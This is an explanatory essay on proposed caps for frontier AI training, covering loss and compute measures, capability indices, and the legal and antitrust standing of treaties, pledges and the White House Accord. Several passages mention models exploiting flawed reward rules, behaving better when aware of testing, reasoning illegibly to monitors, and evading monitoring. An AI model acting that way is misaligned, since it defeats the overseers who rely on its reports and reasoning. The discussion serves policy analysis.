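The model itself may not have changed suddenly either. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step proof, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the proof less than 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent, in about 90 per cent. The same could happen with a cyberattack in which every step has to work, so a jump in danger can be real even if the underlying progress is smooth. Where the jump occurs depends on the length and difficulty of the task. A ten-step attack would become feasible much earlier than a hundred-step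 one, so there may be many small thresholds at different scores, and no single one that a cap could follow.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurement method. Thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

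A shared cap would also have to allow for differences in tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose one developer's tokeniser divides a text into 250 tokens, and that developer's model has an average loss of 0.8 per token. Another developer's tokeniser divides the same text into 200 tokens, and its model averages 1.0. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well. But if the cap prohibited an average loss below 0.9 per token, only the first model would breach it.

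The solution is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score about 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft has already reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test text. It could do this because OpenAI gave permission and both companies use the same tokeniser. So the comparison problem looks solvable, provided companies can agree on a test text.

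### Similar loss, different abilities

Kaplan's main objection would remain even if every company measured loss in the same way. It is that loss misses advances made after pretraining. Pachocki had conceded this, but Kaplan shows how large those advances can be by comparing OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower means better prediction) | Capability score (higher is better) |
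|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have breached the cap, but o3 would have complied despite scoring 12 points higher on capability. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

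According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound. The parties to a safety cap want to know that a permitted model cannot do more than a certain amount, and they cannot learn that from its loss.

The relationship between loss and capability is also loose among recent models. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's own models, loss fell by 0.002 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the capability score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by nearly the same amount, 4.8 points. An unreleased model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower.

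机器之心 also cites a 24 November analysis in which METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores. So far, this is some evidence against Pachocki's expectation that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. The evidence is weak because he expects the effect as models approach the unknown minimum and is mainly concerned with abilities that current benchmarks miss.

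Loss is still informative. Over several years, models with lower loss have generally been more capable, and Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool. But o3 and GPT-4.5 show that a model can pass a dangerous level of capability without reaching the loss that others associate with that level. A loss cap is therefore also set by convention, although it follows capabilities more closely than a compute cap does.

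### How a loss cap would change training

Once a number limits what companies may do, they have a reason to influence it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Companies usually want their models to look better than they are, but under a loss cap, a developer would want its model to look worse at predicting text, which is easy to arrange.

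机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's reply. The developer could change how it reduces the size of the model's adjustments towards the end of pretraining, or add a second objective alongside predicting the next token. It could let the test text drift away from the training text in format. It could also switch to text diffusion, which generates a passage by refining it repeatedly and does not use the ordinary loss. These changes need not make the model worse after reinforcement learning, and the developer would lose almost nothing by making them, since customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a worse score on capability tests, by contrast, the developer would have to make a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice the lie.

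If two training methods worked equally well, a company near the cap would have a reason to choose the one with the higher loss. Kaplan's argument does not assume that developers would cheat deliberately.

Companies can game compute budgets in a different way, by describing capabilities research as something else. To counter this, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define capabilities activities broadly in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, because they think missing such research is worse than including some harmless work.

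A loss cap could also lead developers to change their training methods openly. A company that is barred from improving its pretraining can take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and put it through much more reinforcement learning. It could even include next-token prediction in that later stage, which would continue pretraining under another name. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Kaplan's points, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. Their models might then improve very quickly once the parties raised the limit.

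Kaplan thinks that a shift towards reinforcement learning could be dangerous. In reinforcement learning, the model practises in "environments", each of which combines tasks with a rule for scoring them. If the rule is flawed, the model may learn to exploit it, and more intensive training can strengthen this habit. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, so it is hard to be sure they are all sound.

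Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training together, as evidence that larger pretrained models may be safer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives their scores in an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores are suggestive, but they cover only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which may have made it behave better than it otherwise would. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary.

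Further pretraining also carries a risk, which helps explain why OpenAI wants to limit it. Models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors unable to read it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts this but replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. He considers it riskier to restrict pretraining alone while reinforcement learning continues without limit. Neither he nor Pachocki has shown which danger is greater, but a cap on both stages would at least avoid pushing developers from one to the other.

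### Capability scores and Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score that developers measure after all training is complete. Such a score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, and it would count improvements whether they came from compute, better methods or reinforcement learning. As a rough outside check, Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the ECI, gives o1 and o3 public scores of about 142.7 and 147.1, close to Anthropic's 142.5 and 149. The check is rough because Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and, according to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of the index, is not directly comparable with the public one.

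The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, it estimates a capability c for each model and a difficulty d for each benchmark, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When c equals d, the model should score 50 per cent. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but the formula only fixes the differences between c and d up to a choice of scale. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A cap at 190 would be no more natural than one at 10^26 FLOP, because with other reference scores the same level would have a different number.

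This alone would not rule out a natural threshold, just as water has a boiling point whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A natural threshold would exist if danger changed sharply at some level of general capability, but an average over many benchmarks is unlikely to show such a change. A model with an unremarkable average might be exceptionally good at escaping its monitors. Benchmarks can also run out of difficult tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

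Kaplan therefore wants direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Anthropic already publishes some figures on AI's role in its research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development by August 2026, up from nothing in February. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check such measurements on models that outsiders cannot use.

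Kaplan also supports Amodei's idea that companies should wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) puts the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to examine the model, and its length is hardly based on a natural threshold at which a model becomes safe.

These measures are closer to the danger than loss or compute, but they do not give a clear threshold either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with unusual access to a company's data cannot say with confidence whether a model has crossed the company's own threshold,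 they will find it even harder to recognise a threshold that no one has defined.

### Jumps that nobody can locate beforehand

A cap on any of these measures would therefore be set by convention. Recursive self-improvement is still a serious reason to think that danger might rise abruptly at some point. Gao compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average and dies out if it causes fewer. AI research could have a similar tipping point.

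Suppose that AI capability takes a year to double, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. The doublings come further apart if k is 1.1, but if k is 0.9 they come closer together, and any number of them would take less than ten years in total (1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10). Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but by then AI might be far beyond human control. A small change in k, from just above 1 to just below it, would make an enormous difference, so k = 1 would be a natural threshold in the full sense.

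A developer cannot determine k from a training run, because it depends on how much AI contributes to research, how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and whether chips or data run short. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times during the study. Overall, it judged that Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

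A doubling in speed also doesn't show that k is below 1, because progress could settle at the new pace, as seems to have happened before. Growth in the best public ECI score increased by 90 per cent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch's data on reasoning models then show a steady rise of 14 points a year. The current acceleration may be different, since AI is probably responsible for much of it, but the start of a runaway process would look much like a single lasting increase in speed.

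The parties may have to choose a cap believing that a danger threshold exists but not knowing where it is. The imagined developer is then probably right that its extra one per cent is harmless, but it can't be certain. Suppose that training methods stay the same, that 10^26 FLOP has proved safe, and that danger jumps at some point between there and 10^28 FLOP, equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the first one per cent increase above 10^26 FLOP crosses the threshold is about 1 in 460. If the developer or its competitors used the same argument to justify seventy such increases, each over the largest run so far, training compute would double, and the chance of having crossed the threshold would be about 15 per cent.

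## Does signing a cap create a legal duty?

A signed cap can create a legal duty even if the number doesn't mark a natural danger threshold. The duty depends on who signs, whether the wording shows an intention to be bound, and whether the limit is definite enough to apply. The tests are different for governments and companies.

### Agreements between governments

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China has joined it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts that much of the text reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states even without a treaty. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever the parties call it, so an "accord" or a set of minutes can be a treaty. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith.

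A political commitment can look much like a treaty. Governments negotiate it, sign it and expect each other to keep it, but they do not intend it to bind them under international law. A government that breaks one may lose trust or face retaliation, but it has not acted unlawfully. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states made commitments on borders and human rights. They declared the text ineligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations, which showed that they did not intend it to be legally binding.

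Where the parties have been less clear, a court has to infer their intention from the wording and the circumstances. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting about a long dispute over islands and a sea boundary. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would continue to mediate until May 1991, after which the parties could take the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). When Qatar did so, Bahrain objected that the minutes were not a treaty, and its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was signing one. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the court rejected Bahrain's objection because the minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted and did not merely summarise a discussion. It held that the minister, having signed such a text, could not say afterwards that he had meant only a political understanding.

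A signatory's intention is judged by the text, whatever the signatory privately had in mind. A government that wants a cap to be only a political commitment should say so in the text.

A treaty can also contain both binding and non-binding clauses. Shortly before governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, American negotiators noticed that a sentence on rich countries' emission targets said "shall" where they expected "should". They objected, and the secretariat corrected the word as a typing error. The agreement is a treaty, but that sentence does not oblige anyone to meet a target.

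Many treaties take effect only after governments have ratified them, which means formally confirming their consent. Until then, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties imposes a narrower duty on a state that has signed, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. If the United States and China signed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and one of them rushed through a training run a hundred times larger before ratifying, that might well defeat the treaty's purpose, because the model it was meant to prevent would already exist when it took effect. A run only one per cent over the cap almost certainly would not defeat that purpose.

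Even a treaty in force would not directly stop the developer in the opening example, because treaties bind states. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires governments to prohibit large training runs. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country internationally but cannot be enforced in American courts until Congress passes legislation. If Congress had not yet done so, the developer might be free to train at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, while its government would break international law by allowing it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the government could not use the gap in its own legislation as an excuse.

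There might be no court to hear a complaint that a state broke its cap. The ICJ can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so a treaty between them would need its own clause on disputes. The treaty would still create a legal duty without that clause.

### A declaration by one government

A state can also bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held in *Nuclear Tests* (1974) that these statements bound France because they were public and clear and showed an intention to be bound, even though nobody had formally accepted them or given France anything in return.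 Since France now had a duty to stop, the court found nothing left to decide.

Judges have applied this rule cautiously. In 1975, during a border dispute with what is now Burkina Faso, the president of Mali told a news agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the border through Mali's capital. The ICJ decided in 1986 that his statement did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. France had no such simple way to bind itself to the whole world.

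A presidential statement about AI could fall on either side of this line. If a US president told the United Nations that the country would permit no training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that other states could rely on this, the statement would resemble the French one. If he said the same to a reporter during talks with China, it would be closer to Mali's. Trump is unlikely to make such a declaration. He rejected pre-emptive regulation of AI during his September 2026 visit to the United Nations (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

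### Arbitrary numbers in law

None of these tests requires the agreed number to mark a natural threshold. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date determines which duties each state has, even though nothing about nuclear weapons changed that day. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set a limit of 150 kilotons for underground tests in their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although a 151-kiloton bomb is hardly different from a 150-kiloton one.

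A cap may be harder to escape legally if the parties openly chose an arbitrary number than if they believed the number was scientific. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to withdraw its consent if it was mistaken about a fact that formed an essential basis for that consent. If governments agreed on 10^26 FLOP because they believed that AI became uncontrollable at that point, and later research showed that it did not, a government that wanted to leave could try this argument. It would probably fail if experts had warned of the uncertainty beforehand, because Article 48 does not apply if the state had reason to suspect the error. But if the parties had said from the start that the number was arbitrary, a government could not claim that it had mistaken the number for a scientific threshold.

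A government might instead argue that the cap had become obsolete, since better training methods steadily raise what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do. Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their remaining duties. Hungary made this argument in the 1990s to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing political upheaval and new environmental knowledge, among other things. The ICJ rejected it in 1997, partly because the treaty allowed the parties to take new knowledge into account. Anyone drafting an AI cap today expects training methods to improve, so this argument looks weak too. Drafters can deal with obsolescence by including a procedure for revising the number.

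The law requires some definiteness. A promise to keep AI "at a safe level" gives a judge little to apply. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is much more definite, although the parties should still define which operations count and whether later training is included. If they didn't, the treaty would still stand, and judges would interpret its words by their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A perplexity cap that named neither the test text nor the tokeniser would be harder to interpret, because the same model could be above or below the limit depending on which were used.

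### What companies need for a contract

Companies can make contracts, though not treaties. A contract generally needs an offer, an acceptance, reasonably definite terms and an intention to create legal relations. English and American courts also look for consideration, which means each side gives something in return for the other's promise. A shared cap would easily meet this requirement, because each developer would promise to limit its training in return for the others' promises to do the same.

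English courts presume that businesses intend their agreements to be legally binding unless the businesses say otherwise. In 1913, two English paper manufacturers and their American distributor signed a detailed agreement with a clause stating that it was not a legal agreement and that no court should have jurisdiction over it. After a dispute, the House of Lords held in *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* (1925) that the agreement was not legally binding, though it enforced the individual orders that the manufacturers had accepted. Developers could include a similar clause in an agreement to cap training, so that even a precise limit would create no legal duty.

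A one-sided pledge binds a company less readily than a state. France was bound by its promise even though it received nothing in return. If a developer announces alone that it will not exceed 10^26 FLOP, it receives no consideration in return, so there is ordinarily no contract. American courts sometimes make an exception when someone reasonably relied on a promise and it would be unjust not to enforce it. A competitor that cancelled its own large training run because of the announcement could argue for this exception, but it would have to explain why a sophisticated company relied on a rival's press release without asking for a contract.

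A developer suing over a breach would also have to decide what remedy to ask for. Courts usually award damages for a loss, and a competitor would struggle to prove what it lost because another developer trained with one per cent more compute than the cap allowed. The harm the cap is meant to prevent would fall mostly on people who are not parties to the contract. A well-drafted agreement would therefore fix a sum payable for each breach or allow a party to seek an injunction ordering the other developer to stop. All of this assumes that competition law permits the agreement, since courts will not enforce an illegal one.

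### The White House Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the closest the leading developers have come to a joint commitment. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia, alongside Trump, Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which trains its own large models. Any duty the accord creates does not apply to them.

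The signatories begin the accord by stating that they "believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Leaving safety to each company is almost the opposite of setting a shared limit. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have processes to ensure that their technology behaves as intended and that they promptly resolve any problems.

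Four layers of "controls and audits" follow. The wording appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
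3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The duty to prevent hacking is the most definite of these. If a company's model broke into another company's computers, it would be hard to argue that the company had ensured this would not happen. The rest is much more open to interpretation. Business Standard points out that the companies have no common auditor and no single testing method, and the text does not define when a control is "robust". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress.

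None of the four layers limits training, so a developer that trained with 10^28 FLOP could comply fully as long as its controls and audits were in place.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Altman had this clause in mind when he suggested discussing perplexity limits under the accord. But the clause does not commit the companies to follow any standards or practices they establish. The strongest wording comes near the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", with "this" referring to implementing the controls and audits. If the companies agreed on a cap at one of their meetings, they would need to commit to it separately.

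According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies are committed whether or not anyone requires it of them. This suggests that the signatories did not see their commitment as a legal requirement. MercoPress reports that the accord sets no consequences for breaches.

The accord is probably not legally binding. It cannot be a treaty, because companies are not states. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1952 that an oil concession Iran had granted to a British company was not a treaty. The word "committed" and the six signatures support reading the accord as a contract, but its terms are mostly vague, it is unclear what anyone gave in return, and the signatories presented it as voluntary.

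Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" also suggests that it is not legally binding, since people usually use the phrase when they cannot call a commitment legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he also compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A court would treat the "morally binding" remark as evidence of what the signatories intended, but not as conclusive. The International Court of Justice held that Bahrain had entered a binding agreement even though its foreign minister maintained that he had not signed a treaty. The signatories and officials seem to disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu notes that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

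### How a voluntary pledge can gain legal force

Other laws can give legal effect to a pledge that is not a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose a developer advertises that it never trains above 10^26 FLOP, and customers choose it partly for this reason, but it secretly trains at twice that level. The FTC could take action even though the developer never signed anything.

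This creates a duty to be truthful, not a duty to stop. If the developer sincerely adopted the cap, then changed its mind and said so before exceeding it, its conduct would be hard to call deception. A vague boast about being careful would also be hard to prove false.

The FTC is looking at what AI companies tell the public about safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Neither company had promised to respect a cap, so the inquiry is unlikely to show how the FTC would treat a company that broke such a promise.

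Besides requiring honesty, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the risk frameworks they publish. If one of them wrote into its framework that it would not train above 10^26 FLOP, it would have a legal duty not to exceed that cap. The duty would apply even if nobody else agreed to the cap, and the state would not have to show that a slightly larger model was dangerous.

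The developer can end the duty by changing its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million. If cost scales in proportion to compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, and a one per cent overrun adds another $1 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation would roughly double the cost of that overrun, which may not deter a company with billions in revenue.

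The European Union's AI Act offers several ways to turn a voluntary commitment into a duty. Companies can sign a code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the 2025 code for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply whether or not a company signs, and a company that leaves the code must show in some other way that it meets them. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments the company made in a code.

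The Commission has two further powers that matter more for a cap. It can approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union, though the current code contains no such cap. If it is concerned about a particular model and the provider offers to reduce the risk, it can also make that offer binding by a formal decision. A developer that offered to keep its next training run below 10^26 FLOP could then be held to that limit.

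Finally, a company that raises money from the public can be liable for false statements to investors. Before listing its shares in the United States, it files a registration statement called an S-1. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the statement was made elsewhere, they must usually show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

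Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, shows how a company can limit this risk. The filing, as quoted by thezvi, states that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". An investor could therefore not easily claim to have read Amodei's September essay as a promise that Anthropic would slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing as a whole that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

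Anthropic was similarly careful about its broader aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page document, and a warning that the company could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose. John Coffee, a securities-law scholar at Columbia Law School, explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing such risks limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Such a disclaimer makes a company's general support for pacing a poor basis for a lawsuit, though it does not prevent the company from slowing down.

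According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic also told investors in the same filing that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Amodei announced the delay publicly on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. He added that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can check the dates, but believes that some delay did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

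However, that legal risk protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. Investors would have to show that they lost money because the statement was false. If a company secretly broke a cap and built a better product, its share price might well rise.

### Two model clauses

Suppose that one draft provides that the parties "shall not exceed 10^26 FLOP" in any training run, and another that they "intend to work towards common limits". Their legal effect would depend on where they appeared:

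| Type of text | "shall not exceed 10^26 FLOP" | "intend to work towards common limits" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement between governments | Binding once in force, unless the text shows that it is only political | No duty to accept a limit |
| Signed agreement between companies | Probably a contract, if competition law allows it | No duty to accept a limit |
| Voluntary joint statement by companies | Probably no contract, but secretly ignoring it could be deceptive | Deceptive if a company never had the intention |
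| Developer's framework under SB 53 | Binding until the developer changes it | Very little to comply with |

If the parties had written that they "undertake to negotiate" common limits, they might have to negotiate in good faith, and courts in New York and Delaware have enforced such duties between companies. But the weaker clause uses "intend", which is less likely to create a duty. Bolivia argued before the ICJ that Chile had a duty to negotiate over giving it access to the Pacific, citing decades of notes and statements in which Chile had expressed its willingness to talk. In 2018 the court found that none of these created a legal obligation.

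Stating an intention can still be a lie. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company invited the public to lend it money to improve its buildings and expand its business, when they meant to pay off debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that a man's state of mind is as much a fact "as the state of his digestion". A developer would be misrepresenting a fact about itself if it signed the weaker clause with no intention of ever accepting a limit, but not if it intended to accept one and later changed its mind.

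Under the stronger clause, the developer that wants to train at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP would argue that its overrun is harmless. English judges dealt with a similar argument in *Arcos v. Ronaasen* (1933). A buyer had ordered pieces of wood half an inch thick for making cement barrels. Most of the pieces delivered were up to a sixteenth of an inch too thick but would still have made good barrels. The House of Lords let the buyer reject the wood, even though he seems to have wanted to escape the deal because timber prices had fallen. Lord Atkin wrote that "a ton does not mean about a ton, or a yard about a yard."

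Judges do ignore trivial differences. In a 1912 case, a seller delivered 55 pounds more wheat than the contract's maximum of 4,950 tons, and the court disregarded the excess. The developer's overrun is about 2,000 times larger in proportion. The UK Parliament later softened the rule in *Arcos*, so a business can no longer reject goods over a very slight defect if doing so would be unreasonable, but the seller has still broken the contract. In treaty law, too, the seriousness of a breach mainly affects how the other parties may respond, such as whether they may suspend the treaty.

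Parties that want to forgive small overruns can agree on a margin. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The developer could not have relied on such an allowance, since it planned its extra one per cent in advance.

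## May competing companies lawfully agree to a cap?

A contract between developers is of little use in court if competition law forbids it, and an agreed cap on AI training resembles an ordinary cartel. When cement makers agree to produce less cement, the price rises and builders pay more. If AI developers agree not to train above 10^26 FLOP, their customers wait longer for better models, and the developers save money that competition would have forced them to spend. Even if the developers sincerely want to prevent a disaster, their motive matters less in American law than one might expect.

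### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements per se, meaning without asking what effects the agreement had or why the parties made it. They usually treat price fixing, bid rigging and limits on output this way. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Better pay might well have improved their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal per se. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

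Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs benefits against harms. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), whoever challenges an agreement must show that it substantially harms competition. The parties can answer that it also benefits competition, for example by improving a product. Even then, the challenger wins if a less restrictive agreement could reasonably have achieved the same benefits.

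The choice between the two methods often decides the case. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save a cap that a court classifies as a "naked" restraint, one that serves only to limit competition.

### Safety as a defence

The rule of reason leaves little room for a safety defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and careless designs that would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The court wrote that exempting dangerous goods and services would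 be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

The usual argument for an AI cap is very similar. It holds that competition makes developers hurry and that hurrying is dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would accept this argument for one particular industry. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of competition experts' views, one expert adds that the agencies have no expertise in weighing lost competition against public safety. The expert warns that if they did so for AI, they might have to consider many other social and economic goals.

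### The best arguments on each side

A lawyer attacking the cap would point out that frontier developers compete mainly by making their models more capable, which the cap restricts. An agreement to slow innovation can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment so that none would gain an advantage by installing it first. The carmakers settled without a trial. They were accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying a danger, but both cases involve rivals agreeing not to outdo each other.

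The arbitrary number is also a weakness under the rule of reason. The challenger would ask why the developers needed a limit of 10^26 FLOP when they could have relied on testing, better security or joint safety research. The developers could not show that this number was necessary, since nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous. An openly arbitrary number therefore makes a cap easier to attack in competition law, although it makes a cap harder to escape in treaty law. The developers' best reply is that a workable limit needs some definite number, as a speed limit does.

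A lawyer defending the cap would first argue that it does not limit output. Each company could still sell as much use of its models as it liked, at any price. Under a compute budget like Larsen and Dean's, it might even sell more, because compute would move from capabilities research to serving customers. Courts are also reluctant to condemn unfamiliar arrangements per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games, because college sport cannot exist without some agreement between rivals. The case is of limited help to the companies, because AI can exist without such an agreement and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

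The defence would then need to show a benefit that courts recognise. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court considered an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities on how much financial aid to offer the students they had all admitted. It told the trial judge to take seriously MIT's claim that the agreement helped poorer students attend and gave them more choice. AI developers could likewise argue that a cap leads to models that customers can trust.

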